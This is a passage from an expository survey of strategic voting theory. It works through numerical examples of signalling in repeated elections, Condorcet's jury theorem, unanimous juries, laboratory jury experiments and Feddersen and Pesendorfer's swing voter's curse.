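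The model assumes that everyone knows how the others feel about the first project. If Ann were unsure of the count, her vote against the project might defeat it. The incentive to vote insincerely also weakens as the reduced weight approaches 1. In a committee of 21 with four people in the minority, the incentive disappears at weights of about 0.84 and above if no other member of the majority votes insincerely.

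Dislike of seeing colleagues lose twice can restore sincere voting, but it may have to be strong. Biard and colleagues consider a committee of 51 with a minority of five, in which a project is worth at most 1 to anyone. Their figures imply that if the winners have no vote on the second project, everyone may vote sincerely as long as seeing one colleague lose twice lowers a member's payoff by at least 0.5. If the winners keep half a vote, the reduction has to be at least 3.1.

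### Votes as signals

Even when a vote does not change the winner, it changes the count, and politicians may use the count to decide what to do next. In *Pivots Versus Signals in Elections*, Meirowitz and Shotts (2007) model two elections in a row. In the first, people choose between two fixed policies. Two new candidates then use the vote count to estimate the median voter's favourite policy, and both adopt that estimate as their platform in the second election.

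In the example, three voters have favourite policies that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each voter's loss is the distance between her favourite and the policy chosen. The first election is between 0.5 and 1. If it were the only election, voters with favourites below 0.75 would vote for 0.5 and the rest for 1. If only the second election mattered, the dividing line would be 0.5. When both matter, it is about 0.65. The later policy depends on the first result as follows.

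| Votes for policy 1 in the first election | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later policy | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Suppose Ann's favourite is 0.7, which is 0.1 closer to ½ than to 1. Her vote decides the first election if the other two split, which has probability 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.46. On average, voting for 1 instead of ½ therefore moves the first policy about 0.05 farther from her favourite, but it brings the later policy about 0.13 closer. She should vote for 1, even though she prefers ½.

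In a large electorate, both effects of a vote are small. To compare them, suppose that everyone whose favourite is below 0.6 votes for ½ and everyone whose favourite is above 0.6 votes for 1, and consider a voter whose favourite is exactly 0.6.

| Voters | Chance that the others tie | Gain in the first election from voting for ½ | Gain in later policy from voting for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
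| 1,001 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0008 |
| 10,001 | 2 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹² | 0.00008 |

As the number of voters grows, the chance of a tie falls exponentially, while one vote's effect on later policy falls only in inverse proportion. The candidates will settle near 0.5, so one more vote for 1 pulls them towards this voter. She and people just below her should therefore vote for 1, so the dividing line cannot stay at 0.6. In equilibrium it is about 0.54 with 1,001 voters and 0.51 with 10,001. Meirowitz and Shotts prove that it tends to the median favourite, whatever the two policies in the first election are. The line would also be there if the first election were only an opinion poll.

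In Kenneth Shotts's earlier model, moderate voters abstain from the first election to show that they are moderate. Hummel (2011) proves in *Abstention and signaling in large repeated elections* that this abstention vanishes as the electorate grows, but that signalling remains the dominant motive.

This dominance depends on voters knowing almost exactly how preferences are distributed. If the two sides' shares are uncertain, the chance of a tie also falls only in inverse proportion to the number of voters, so both effects shrink at the same rate and either can be larger. Signalling doesn't explain high turnout either, because moving policy by 0.00008 is hardly worth the effort of voting.

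The same conflict can arise when voters share a goal but have different evidence. Razin (2003), in *Signaling and election motivations in a voting model with common values*, studies candidates who adjust their policies to the election result. He finds that voters' wish to elect the right candidate conflicts with their wish to inform the winner. According to Meirowitz and Shotts, his model has equilibria in which evidence for liberal policies makes a voter more likely to vote for the conservative candidate.

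### Mandates and extreme parties

In *Voting as communicating*, McMurray (2017) also assumes common values, but gives voters no reason to care who wins. Policies run from −1 to 1, and one of them is best for everybody. Each citizen has a private hunch, of varying reliability, about which one it is. All the candidates want the best policy and have no information except the votes, so whichever candidate wins adopts her best estimate from the vote totals.

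Suppose three citizens vote for a left-wing or a right-wing party according to their hunches, which are all as reliable as the model allows. By Bayes's rule, a 2–1 win for the right leads to a policy of about 0.15, and a 3–0 win leads to 0.42, so a larger margin in this model is a *mandate* for bolder policy.

With four parties, a vote for an extreme party moves policy further than a vote for a moderate one. Suppose people with hunches above ½ or below −½ vote for the extreme parties, and each of the two moderate parties already has one vote. If Ann abstains, the policy is 0. If she votes for the moderate right, it is about 0.08, and if she votes for the extreme right, it is 0.25. With a hunch of 0.9, her best estimate of the right policy is about 0.3, so she should vote for the extreme party. With a hunch of 0.3, her estimate is about 0.1, so a vote for the extreme party would move policy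 too far. Some people with very weak hunches abstain because even a vote for a moderate party would move policy too far.

A vote for a party with no chance of winning is therefore not wasted in this model. McMurray's example is a left-wing American who votes Green to push whichever major candidate wins to the left. But in the model it makes no difference which candidate wins. A Green voter would usually care who wins, so she would also have to consider the risk of helping to elect the Republican.

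New York voters can avoid that risk because minor parties there can endorse a major party's candidate. In the 2010 election for governor, people could vote for Andrew Cuomo as a Democrat or on the lines of the Working Families and Independence parties. He and his Republican opponent, Carl Paladino, each received more than a tenth of their votes on minor-party lines. Those voters may have wanted to influence the winner or simply enjoyed supporting the smaller party.

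There is better evidence that politicians respond to margins. McMurray cites a 2015 study by Faravelli and colleagues, who found that members of Congress change how they vote in proportion to their most recent margin of victory. He also notes that George W. Bush announced his defence secretary's resignation immediately after the Republicans' losses in the 2006 midterm elections, even though he could not run for president again. Signalling requires politicians to respond in this way, but we cannot tell from their responses how many people vote to send a signal.

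## A jury with one aim and unequal evidence

Suppose now that everyone on Ann's street wants whichever arrangement is safer for children. The residents have common values, but each has different evidence about which arrangement is safer. They hold one vote to decide, without discussing it first, and nobody may abstain. Jurors in American federal criminal trials may not abstain either, as Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2014) point out in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting*. No resident has any reason to mislead another, yet voting as one's own evidence suggests is not always a best response.

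### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people choose between two options by majority vote, and each is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. Then the majority is right more often than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of 3, 83 per cent in a group of 21 and 98 per cent in a group of 101.

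Adding two people to a group can change its decision only if one vote separated the two sides and both newcomers vote with the losing side. This sometimes corrects a mistake and sometimes overturns a correct decision. When each person is right 60 per cent of the time, corrections outnumber new mistakes by three to two, so the larger group is right more often.

The theorem depends heavily on independence. If all 101 residents relied on the same traffic survey, they would be right exactly as often as the survey. The theorem also tacitly assumes that people vote for the option their evidence favors, an assumption that Austen-Smith and Banks questioned.

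### Learning from a tie

Each resident watches the street for an hour. In state A, closing the street is safer, and she sees a near miss with probability 0.75. In state B, keeping it open is safer, and she sees one with probability 0.40. The two states are equally likely to begin with. A near miss is therefore a signal for A, and a quiet hour, which has probability 0.60 in state B and 0.25 in state A, is a signal for B. *Voluntary Voting* (Krishna and Morgan, 2008) uses the same example, with signals that are right with probability 0.75 in one state and 0.60 in the other.

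Ann sees a near miss, which makes the odds on A 0.75 to 0.40, or 1.875 to 1. If she decided alone, she would close the street. Voting to close is both her sincere vote and her informative vote. A quiet hour would have been stronger evidence, with odds of 2.4 to 1 on B, because near misses are fairly common even on a safe street.

Now suppose seven residents vote, and the other six vote as their signals point. Ann's vote matters only if they split three to three, in which case three of them saw a near miss and three did not. Together with hers, that makes four near misses and three quiet hours. Each near miss multiplies the odds on A by 1.875, and each quiet hour divides them by 2.4, so the odds are

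$$\frac{1.875^4}{2.4^3} = \frac{12.36}{13.82} \approx 0.89$$

State B is now slightly more likely than state A, so Ann should vote to keep the street open. Most of the seven signals, including her own, favour closing, but each quiet hour is stronger evidence than each near miss. Half of the other residents saw a near miss, which is closer to the 40 per cent she would expect in state B than to the 75 per cent she would expect in state A.

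With $2n$ other voters, the odds on A after a near miss and a tie are

$$1.875 \times 0.78125^{\,n}$$

The second number is 1.875 divided by 2.4, the combined effect of one near miss and one quiet hour. The odds are 1.46 with three residents, 1.14 with five and 0.89 with seven. Sincere voting is therefore an equilibrium for three or five residents but not for seven or more. A resident who has had a quiet hour never has this problem, because a tie among the others strengthens her evidence for B.

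In the seven-person case, Ann's sincere vote to close makes the right result only about one percentage point less likely than if she switched. The others tie with probability 0.132 in state A and 0.276 in state B, so voting to close instead of switching changes the chance of the right result by 0.652 × 0.132 − 0.348 × 0.276, or about −0.01. With 21 residents, the loss is more than three percentage points.

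A larger difference in signal quality can make sincere voting a mistake even with three voters. *Manipulations in Democracy? (2024)* gives an example in which each voter's signal is right with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.6 in the other. A voter with a signal for the first state is pivotal only if the other two signals disagree. There are then two signals for that state and one against it, which puts the odds of that state at 2.25² / 6, or 0.84, so she should vote against her signal.

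### When some voters ignore their signals

Ann should switch only because the other voters vote sincerely. If every resident voted for B regardless of what she had seen, a tie would be impossible and the ballots would contain no evidence. Like other unanimous votes, that is an equilibrium, but it ignores everything the residents have learned.

There is a better equilibrium in between. Residents who had a quiet hour vote for B, and those who saw a near miss vote for A with some probability $x$ and for B otherwise. As $x$ falls, a vote for B becomes weaker evidence of a quiet hour, while a vote for A still proves that the voter saw a near miss. A tie then favours B less strongly. In equilibrium, $x$ is just low enough that a tie leaves a resident with a near miss indifferent between the two ballots:

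$$1.875 \left[\frac{0.75x\,(1-0.75x)}{0.40x\,(1-0.40x)}\right]^n = 1$$

Solving this for groups of different sizes gives the following table. The last two columns average over the two states.

| Residents | Share with a near miss who vote for A in equilibrium | Group right if all vote sincerely | Group right in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
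| 7 | 98% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 21 | 91% | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| 101 | 88% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Sincere voting gives A 75 per cent of the votes on average in state A, but gives B only 60 per cent in state B. Insincere votes for B increase B's margin in state B, which is too small, at the expense of A's margin in state A, which is larger than it needs to be. In very large groups $x$ approaches 87 per cent, and the better option gets about 65 per cent of the vote in either state.

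Large electorates can therefore still choose correctly when voters are strategic, a result that Krishna and Morgan credit to Feddersen and Pesendorfer. But Krishna and Morgan add that the behaviour behind it "may be deemed implausible", because people vote insincerely and also at random. An indifferent resident has no reason to choose A exactly 91 per cent of the time. The figure could instead describe a population in which nine of every hundred residents with a near miss always vote for B, though this does not explain why the population would split in the right proportion. At least in this example, failing to reach the equilibrium does little harm, since a group of 101 sincere voters chooses wrongly about one time in a hundred.

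### Matching the rule to the evidence

Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, sincere voting is an equilibrium if the signals are equally good in both states, the states are equally likely, and the two mistakes are equally bad. When the other votes tie, the signals behind them cancel out, so a voter's best choice depends only on her own signal. Krishna and Morgan treat this as a special case, because with any difference in signal quality, sincere voting stops being an equilibrium once the group is large enough.

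A different voting rule can make Ann's best vote match her signal again. Suppose the council requires five votes out of seven to close the street. If the others vote as their signals point, Ann's vote matters only when exactly four of the other six saw a near miss. If she saw one too, there are five near misses and two quiet hours, the odds on A are 4 to 1, and she should vote to close. If she had a quiet hour, there are four near misses and three quiet hours, the odds are 0.89 to 1, and she should vote to keep the street open. When everyone votes this way, the group is right 83 per cent of the time, one percentage point more than under simple majority.

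Austen-Smith and Banks proved more generally that when all members of a committee are equally skilled, informative voting is an equilibrium exactly when the voting rule makes the best use of informative votes.

The same link helps when the prior is strong. In the earlier case, everyone starts out 90 per cent sure that closing is safer, and each of five residents has a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time in either state. A sincere resident then votes to close the street whatever her signal. If all five vote sincerely, the street always closes, which is the right decision 90 per cent of the time. Informative voting under simple majority would be right only 84 per cent of the time, because a 3–2 split of signals against closing would override the prior.

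The best rule keeps the street open only if at least four residents vote for that. Informative voting is then an equilibrium, and the group is right 92.5 per cent of the time. Informative voting is not sincere here, because a resident whose signal favours keeping the street open votes for an option that she would reject if she decided alone. Her vote is still rational, because it affects the outcome only when exactly three others share her signal, and four signals to one are enough to outweigh the prior.

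### Voters of unequal skill

Austen-Smith and Banks's result covers committees whose members are equally good judges. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, show that the link holds in only one direction when some members are better judges than others.

They consider a committee of two in which one member is always right and the other nearly always. Suppose the two are doctors deciding on a risky operation that is slightly more likely to succeed than to fail, and the weaker doctor is right 95 per cent of the time. If both vote as they judge, the best rule that counts their votes equally is to operate if at least one votes for it. The panel then makes a mistake about one time in forty, when the operation would fail and the weaker doctor wrongly supports it. If she always votes against operating, the expert's vote decides, and the panel is never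 wrong. So informative voting is not a best response for her, even under the best rule that counts their votes equally.

In their other example, the committee has one expert who is always right and two members who are right, say, 70 per cent of the time. The two states are equally likely. Under simple majority, informative voting gives the right result 91 per cent of the time. A non-expert who always voted for the same option would lower this to 85 per cent, so no one gains by deviating alone, and informative voting is an equilibrium. But the committee would always be right if one non-expert always voted for the first option and the other always voted for the second, because their votes would cancel and the expert would decide.

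Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove two general results that explain these examples. The first is that informative voting is rational under the best of all possible rules, including those that give members unequal weights. If a member could gain by distorting her vote, the committee could improve the rule by building that distortion into it. The second is that if informative voting is rational under a rule that counts votes equally, no other rule that counts votes equally is better. When members are equally skilled, the best rule overall counts votes equally, so together the two imply Austen-Smith and Banks's result.

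Voters can also differ in how much evidence they have. *Manipulations in Democracy?* models judges who receive different numbers of equally reliable signals and each vote with the majority of their own. With symmetric states and simple majority rule, this is an equilibrium, but it can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose three of the first judge's seven signals favour conviction, along with one of the second judge's three and all three of the third judge's. Seven of the thirteen signals favour conviction, but the judges acquit by two votes to one.

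### Unanimous juries

For most kinds of evidence, requiring every juror to vote for conviction is far from the best rule for using informative votes. People usually defend the requirement by arguing that it protects the innocent, even though it lets more of the guilty go free. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show how strategic voting undermines this defence.

Suppose twelve jurors are equally averse to convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one, and start with even odds of guilt. Each receives a signal that is right seven times in ten. One juror's signal points to innocence, and everyone else votes according to their signals. Her vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. In that case there are eleven guilty signals against her one, and the odds of guilt are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. She should therefore vote to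 convict, even if she required 99.9 per cent certainty of guilt.

But if every juror reasoned this way, a vote to convict would no longer be evidence of guilt. In the symmetric equilibrium, jurors with guilty signals always vote to convict, and those with innocent signals do so 82 per cent of the time. The next table compares the resulting mistakes, for juries of three sizes, with those under sincere voting when conviction needs only a majority.

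| Jurors | Unanimity: innocent convicted | Unanimity: guilty acquitted | Majority: innocent convicted | Majority: guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 50% | 22% | 22% |
| 6 | 19% | 48% | 7% | 26% |
| 12 | 21% | 48% | 4% | 12% |

Under unanimity, a larger jury convicts more innocent defendants. Being pivotal becomes stronger evidence of guilt as the jury grows, so more jurors vote against their signals. Majority rule does better on both counts with six or twelve jurors, but with three, unanimity protects the innocent better.

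The rate of wrongful convictions depends heavily on the jurors' standard of proof. If all twelve want to be at least 90 per cent sure before they convict, the share of innocent defendants convicted falls to about 0.5 per cent, but 86 per cent of guilty defendants go free. The wrongful conviction rate is still thousands of times higher than it would be if every juror voted according to her own signal.

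### Why good equilibria exist

Austen-Smith and Banks wrote in their abstract that nobody had yet given a satisfactory rational-choice basis for the claim that majorities do better than individuals. In 1998 Andrew McLennan supplied one with a short argument. Suppose all voters have the same payoffs, and some set of strategies, one for each voter, gives the highest expected payoff. If any voter could gain by changing her strategy, everyone would gain, and the set would not have been the best. It is therefore an equilibrium.

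So whenever sincere voting would do well, some equilibrium does at least as well. Condorcet's conclusion therefore still holds, even though his assumption that people vote sincerely does not. In the street example, 21 residents decide correctly 93.1 per cent of the time in equilibrium, compared with 91.0 per cent under sincere voting.

McLennan's argument does not guarantee that people will find the best equilibrium, and there are usually bad ones too, such as everybody voting for B. It also takes the voting rule as given. Under unanimity, the lowest average error the twelve jurors can achieve without talking is 30 per cent, which is no better than one juror deciding alone. They reach it if eleven always vote to convict and one follows her signal. The symmetric equilibrium is worse, with an average error of 34 per cent, compared with 8 per cent under majority rule.

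### Hung juries and straw votes

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997) adds two features of real juries to this model, the possibility of a mistrial and some communication among jurors before they vote. Either feature can make sincere voting an equilibrium, and in those equilibria unanimity produces fewer mistaken verdicts than any other rule.

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, one vote against conviction acquits the defendant. According to Povilonis (2026), however, 49 American states require a jury in a serious criminal case to be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a jury that disagrees is hung. Under that rule, a juror is pivotal whenever the other eleven all vote the same way, whether to convict or to acquit, because her dissent would hang the jury.

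Suppose her signal favours innocence and the others vote as their signals point. From her point of view, eleven votes to acquit are 7/3 times as likely as eleven votes to convict. In either case she would like to join the others, because their evidence is overwhelming. She has to cast one vote without knowing which case she is in, so she should match the likelier one and vote to acquit. With these signals, sincere voting is an equilibrium as long as a mistrial is no more than roughly 7/3 times as bad for one kind of defendant as for the other. If prosecutors rarely retried anyone, a mistrial would amount to an acquittal, which does no harm when the defendant is innocent and a great deal when the defendant is guilty, and the original problem would return.

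Mistrials alone are not a practical answer. If all twelve jurors voted sincerely, only about one verdict in 26,000 would be wrong, but they would reach a verdict in only 1.4 per cent of trials.

Letting the jurors talk before they vote is the more important change. If each juror honestly reports her signal in a straw vote, they all have the same evidence when they vote on the verdict, so they agree about what to do and no one learns anything new from being pivotal. With twelve jurors, seven guilty signals are enough to convict, and a unanimous jury makes the same decisions as a majority would, with the much lower error rates in the last row of the table. Honesty in the straw vote is also a best response by Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's argument, because the reports feed into a decision that makes the best use of the signals.

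This works because the jurors share a standard of proof. Suppose Ann wants to be 90 per cent sure before she convicts, while Bea is satisfied with anything above even odds. Seven guilty signals out of twelve make guilt 84 per cent likely, which is enough for Bea but not for Ann. If seven of the others report guilty signals and Bea's signal favours innocence, Ann will block the conviction if Bea reports honestly. If Bea claims a guilty signal, the count rises to eight and Ann votes to convict. Bea's report changes the verdict only in this situation, so she has a reason to lie. If Ann understands this, she has a reason to discount what Bea tells her.

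### Juries in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people a decision like a jury's, varying the number of votes needed to convict and whether the group could deliberate first. Bhattacharya and colleagues report in their literature review that, under unanimity and without deliberation, between 30 and 50 per cent of participants with a signal of innocence voted to convict. For signals that are right seven times in ten, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts a rate of 31 per cent in a jury of three and 65 per cent in a jury of six. As the theory predicts, not everyone voted sincerely, but the upper end of the observed range is well short of 65 per cent.

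The group decisions fitted the model less well than the individual votes did. Unanimity magnifies small differences in how people vote. If jurors with innocent signals vote to convict 65 per cent of the time, a jury of six convicts an innocent defendant about 19 per cent of the time. If they vote to convict half the time, that rate falls to about 8 per cent. A model can therefore predict individual votes fairly well and still be badly wrong about how often juries convict innocent defendants.

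Majority rule offers a cleaner test of the reasoning about ties because it treats the two options alike. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran majority votes with signals that were more accurate in one state than in the other, as on Ann's street. Participants voted against their signals significantly more often when everyone had to vote than when they could abstain. When abstention was allowed, nearly everyone who voted did so sincerely. Groups reached the right decision between 85 and 90 per cent of the time whether or not voting was compulsory. These results match the equilibrium predictions, but votes against a signal do not by themselves prove that people worked out what a tie would imply.

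Goeree and Yariv's *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011) compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups whose members had the same interests and in groups whose members' interests conflicted. Without communication, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the directions that the theory predicts. When participants could talk freely before voting, the differences between the rules shrank considerably and decisions improved under all of them. Participants learned from one another and decided better even in groups with conflicting interests, where some members might have gained by lying as Bea did.

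Participants in these experiments held simple signals that they could pass on in a sentence. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich leave communication out of their model partly because private information may be closer to intuition, which people form over a lifetime and cannot easily explain. A juror who distrusts a witness but cannot say why may be unable to share that evidence with the other jurors. She can then use it only through her vote, so what a tie implies about the others' impressions matters again.

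## Uninformed voters who may abstain: the swing voter's curse

Each resident in the traffic example had some evidence and had to vote. In most elections people may abstain, and many know very little about the question. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that such a voter may do best by abstaining, even if she thinks one option is probably better.

### One informed voter

"The Swing Voter's Curse" opens with an example in which voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is either costly or cheap. Everyone prefers the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it is costly. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The uninformed voters all put the chance of a high cost at 0.9.

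Suppose Ann is uninformed and all the other uninformed voters vote sincerely, for the status quo. If the cost is high, the informed voters also vote for the status quo, and Ann's vote changes nothing. If the cost is low, the informed voters vote for the alternative, and the result may be close. Ann's vote can therefore matter only if the alternative is better, so she should vote for it. But if all the uninformed voters did that, a vote could matter only if the status quo was better, so each of them should switch back.

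Now suppose the other uninformed voters abstain. If two or more people are informed, they agree with one another and Ann cannot change the result. If exactly one is informed, Ann's vote matters only if it contradicts that person's vote, and then it turns a correct decision into a coin toss. If a correct decision is worth 1, voting for the status quo lowers her expected payoff by 0.05 compared with abstaining, because it contradicts the informed voter with probability 0.1. Voting for the alternative lowers it by 0.45. Ann should therefore abstain, even though if she decided alone she would choose the status quo and be right nine times in ten.

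Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the *swing voter's curse*. The swing voter is the one whose ballot decides the election. By abstaining, Ann leaves the decision to people who want what she wants and know more than she does.

### The winner's curse

The name comes from the *winner's curse* in auctions. Suppose ten oil companies bid for a lease worth 100, and their estimates of its value are spread evenly between 80 and 120. The highest estimate is about 116 on average. If every company bids its estimate, the winner pays too much, because it wins only when all its rivals' estimates are lower. A careful bidder therefore asks what she would learn from winning, just as a careful voter asks what she would learn from being pivotal.

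The analogy with auctions has limits. A bidder can protect herself by lowering her bid as far as she likes, but a voter has only three choices. Winning an auction always suggests that the winner's estimate was too high. What a voter learns from being pivotal depends on how the others vote, and it may be a reason to vote for a particular candidate instead of abstaining. Bidders are also rivals. In markets where traders compete like this, poorly informed people have reason to leave to avoid losing money to the others, and trade can stop altogether. Voters who share an aim are not harmed when other voters know more than they do.

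### Partisans and independents

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's full model adds partisans of both candidates. Each potential voter may turn out to be a partisan of the status quo, a partisan of the alternative, an independent, or not a voter at all, so nobody knows exactly how many people can vote. Everyone has the same chance of learning the state of the world, and the rest know only the prior.

Partisans have private preferences, so voting for their own candidate is still a dominant strategy. Informed independents are in the same position, since nothing that others know could change their minds. Only the uninformed independents have to consider what being pivotal implies. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove four propositions about the equilibria:

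- An uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for the two candidates strictly prefers to abstain.
- If the uninformed independents are too few to make up the difference between the two groups of partisans, then in a large electorate they all vote for the candidate with fewer partisans.
- If there are enough of them, some vote for that candidate, just enough to cancel the difference, and the rest abstain.
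- In a large electorate, the winner is almost certainly the candidate who would have won if everyone had known the state.

Their illustration uses the party loyalties that American voters reported in 1990, when 36 per cent were Democrats, 28 per cent Republicans and 36 per cent independents. If the winning margin is 5 per cent, the model implies that about 10 per cent of the independents are informed. Suppose the larger group of partisans supports the status quo. Among 1,000 people, there are 360 partisans of the status quo, 280 partisans of the alternative, 36 informed independents and 324 uninformed independents. About 80 of the uninformed independents vote for the alternative, giving each side 360 votes, and the 36 informed independents decide the election. The other 244 uninformed independents, about 24 per cent of the electorate, abstain.

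To see why the number settles at 80, suppose that only 40 of the uninformed vote for the alternative. If the alternative is better, the expected vote is 356 for it and 360 for the status quo. If the status quo is better, the expected vote is 396 for it and 320 for the alternative. A tie is more than 50 times as likely when the alternative is better. That outweighs even a prior of nine to one for the status quo, so another uninformed voter should vote for the alternative. If more than 80 do so, the same reasoning favours voting for the status quo. In a large electorate the prior hardly affects how many people vote or for whom, but a strong prior can in a small one.

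Sincere voting would do much worse. If all the uninformed voters backed the status quo because they thought it 90 per cent likely to be better, it would always win, and the worse candidate would therefore win one time in ten. When 10,000 people behave as in the illustration, the better candidate wins more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

The propositions also cover electorates where partisans have more weight. With 490 partisans of the status quo and 150 of the alternative, all 324 uninformed independents vote for the alternative rather than abstain, and the 36 informed voters still decide the outcome. With 520 and 120, the status quo wins whatever the independents do, as it would if everybody knew the state.

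Feddersen and Pesendorfer offer these figures as an illustration, not a test. About a third of the independents in their example vote, close to the 37 per cent of real independents who said they voted in 1990. But all the partisans in the model vote, while only 53 to 55 per cent of real partisans said they did.

The model also reverses the usual link between close elections and turnout. If 30 per cent of the independents were informed instead of 10 per cent, abstention would fall from 24 to 17 per cent, while the winning margin would rise from 5 to 13 per cent. More people would vote even though each vote was less likely to be pivotal. The result holds only if voting takes no effort, since even a small burden would keep nearly everyone, including partisans, at home in a large electorate.

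### An error in the proof

The first proposition is the swing voter's curse itself, and its published proof contained a mistake. Add Ann's expected gain from voting for the status quo to her expected gain from voting for the alternative, both compared with abstaining. Exact ties drop out of the sum, because in a tie one ballot helps as much as the other harms. Only the near-ties are left:

$$\tfrac12 \sum_z \Pr(z)\,(b_z - w_z)$$

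Here $b_z$ is the chance that the better candidate is one vote behind in state $z$, and $w_z$ is the chance that the worse candidate is. If Ann is indifferent between the two ballots, her two gains are equal, so if their sum is negative, both are negative and she should abstain.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued that informed votes always make the better candidate less likely than the other to trail by one vote. That is true when the two groups of partisans are equal, but not in the illustration. If all the uninformed voters abstained there, the alternative could expect 316 votes to the status quo's 360 even when the alternative was better, so it would be more likely than the status quo to trail by one vote.

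Bahar Leventoglu discovered the mistake, and Fey and Kim (2000) corrected the proof in a comment on the paper. The result still holds. When the alternative is better, it trails by 44 votes, and near-ties give Ann some reason to vote. When the status quo is better, it leads by 116 votes, and near-ties give her a stronger reason not to vote. If she is indifferent, near-ties also matter more in this second, more lopsided state, because exact ties make up a smaller share of her chance of being pivotal there. Fey and Kim add that the other three propositions never depended on the mistake.

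### Independents who want opposite things

Delegation makes sense only if the informed voters want what Ann wants. Kim and Fey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, study independents who disagree about what to do in each state. *Matchers* want the status quo in the state that favours it and the alternative in the other, and *nonmatchers* want the reverse. This disagreement can arise in an open primary, where a party's members want its most able candidate and voters from the other party want its weakest.

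If matchers outnumber nonmatchers, the informed votes on balance favor the option the matchers want. An uninformed matcher who is indifferent between the two ballots then prefers to abstain, as before, but an uninformed nonmatcher who is indifferent strictly prefers to vote, because abstaining would leave the decision to people who mostly want the opposite.

The election may then choose the candidate that most voters oppose. Suppose an electorate of 1,000 has 280 partisans of the status quo, 400 matchers and 320 nonmatchers, and one in ten independents is informed. In one equilibrium, the uninformed matchers abstain, while 284 of the 288 uninformed nonmatchers vote for the alternative and offset the partisans. In the state where matchers want the alternative, it wins by about 324 votes to 316, although the 600 partisans and nonmatchers would prefer the status quo. In a large enough electorate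 with the same proportions, the alternative is almost certain to win in that state. Kim and Fey show that such an election can leave up to two-thirds of voters with the candidate they do not want.

In a large electorate, the uninformed nonmatchers in this equilibrium are indifferent between the two ballots only if the race is about equally close in both states, and here the expected margin is eight votes in each. If fewer of them voted for the alternative, a tie would be more likely in the state where they want the status quo than in the other, and each of them would do better voting for the status quo.

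### Degrees of expertise

In these models, people know either everything or nothing. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, gives each citizen a private opinion about which of two policies is better, with reliability ranging from that of a coin toss to certainty. Citizens share the same aim, and each knows how reliable her own opinion is. In equilibrium, those whose reliability is above some threshold vote sincerely, for the policy they think is better, and the rest abstain.

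One might expect the threshold to rise towards certainty as the electorate grows, since even someone who is right 99 per cent of the time will have thousands of better-informed fellow citizens. But it stops well short of that. In a large electorate, the threshold $T$ satisfies

$$\frac{T}{1-T} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar q}{1-\bar q}}$$

where $\bar q$ is the average reliability of the people who vote. Suppose reliability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Then $T$ is about 0.71 and $\bar q$ about 0.85. The better policy is one vote ahead 5.8 times as often as it is one vote behind, however many people vote. Exact ties favour neither policy, and when they are included, a mistaken vote is 2.4 times as likely to be pivotal as a correct one. Someone who is right 71 per cent of the time has odds of 2.4 to 1 of being right, so for her voting and abstaining are equally good.

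In this example 59 per cent of citizens vote. Turnout is 52 per cent if high expertise is rarer, and 56 per cent if even the best-informed citizen is right only 51 per cent of the time. These figures resemble turnout in many national elections, although the model assumes that voting takes no time or effort.

McMurray also proves that the best level of participation is an equilibrium. With an average of 20 citizens whose reliability is spread evenly, the group chooses wrongly about 1.1 per cent of the time if everyone votes and about 0.5 per cent if only those above the 0.71 threshold do. Abstention can help because an ordinary ballot counts every opinion equally, and people with weak opinions can give theirs no weight by not voting. But if only people who are right at least 90 per cent of the time vote, the error rate is 2.3 per cent, because there are only about four of them on average.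 Compulsory voting and efforts to keep badly informed people from voting can therefore both do harm.

The model fits election margins less well. In the three examples, the better policy wins by 70, 52 and 1 per cent of the votes. McMurray points out that wide margins are common, as in the Texas liquor referenda, which were hard to explain with the costly-voting model. But a margin below 5 per cent would require voters to be right, on average, less than 52.5 per cent of the time. So in a close national election, either voters know almost nothing about which candidate is better, or many of them disagree because they want different things. The second seems more plausible, and it weakens the case for delegation.

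### Roll-off

Voters often fill in part of the ballot and leave the rest blank, which political scientists call *roll-off*. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution, almost a third fewer. The effort of getting to the polls cannot explain the gap, because these voters were already there.

Fatigue does not explain it well either, because the amendment came first on the Illinois ballot. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) cites research on California's ballot the same year, which found that over 35 per cent of those who voted for governor abstained on whether to retain state supreme court judges. Only 2 per cent of them abstained on two ballot propositions seven places further down. The swing voter's curse would explain the difference if voters knew little about the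 judges and more about the propositions.

But people may also skip a contest because they do not care who wins, which takes no reasoning about informed voters. The swing voter's curse is the stronger claim that people abstain even though they would choose one option if they were deciding alone. Ballot counts cannot show which is happening.

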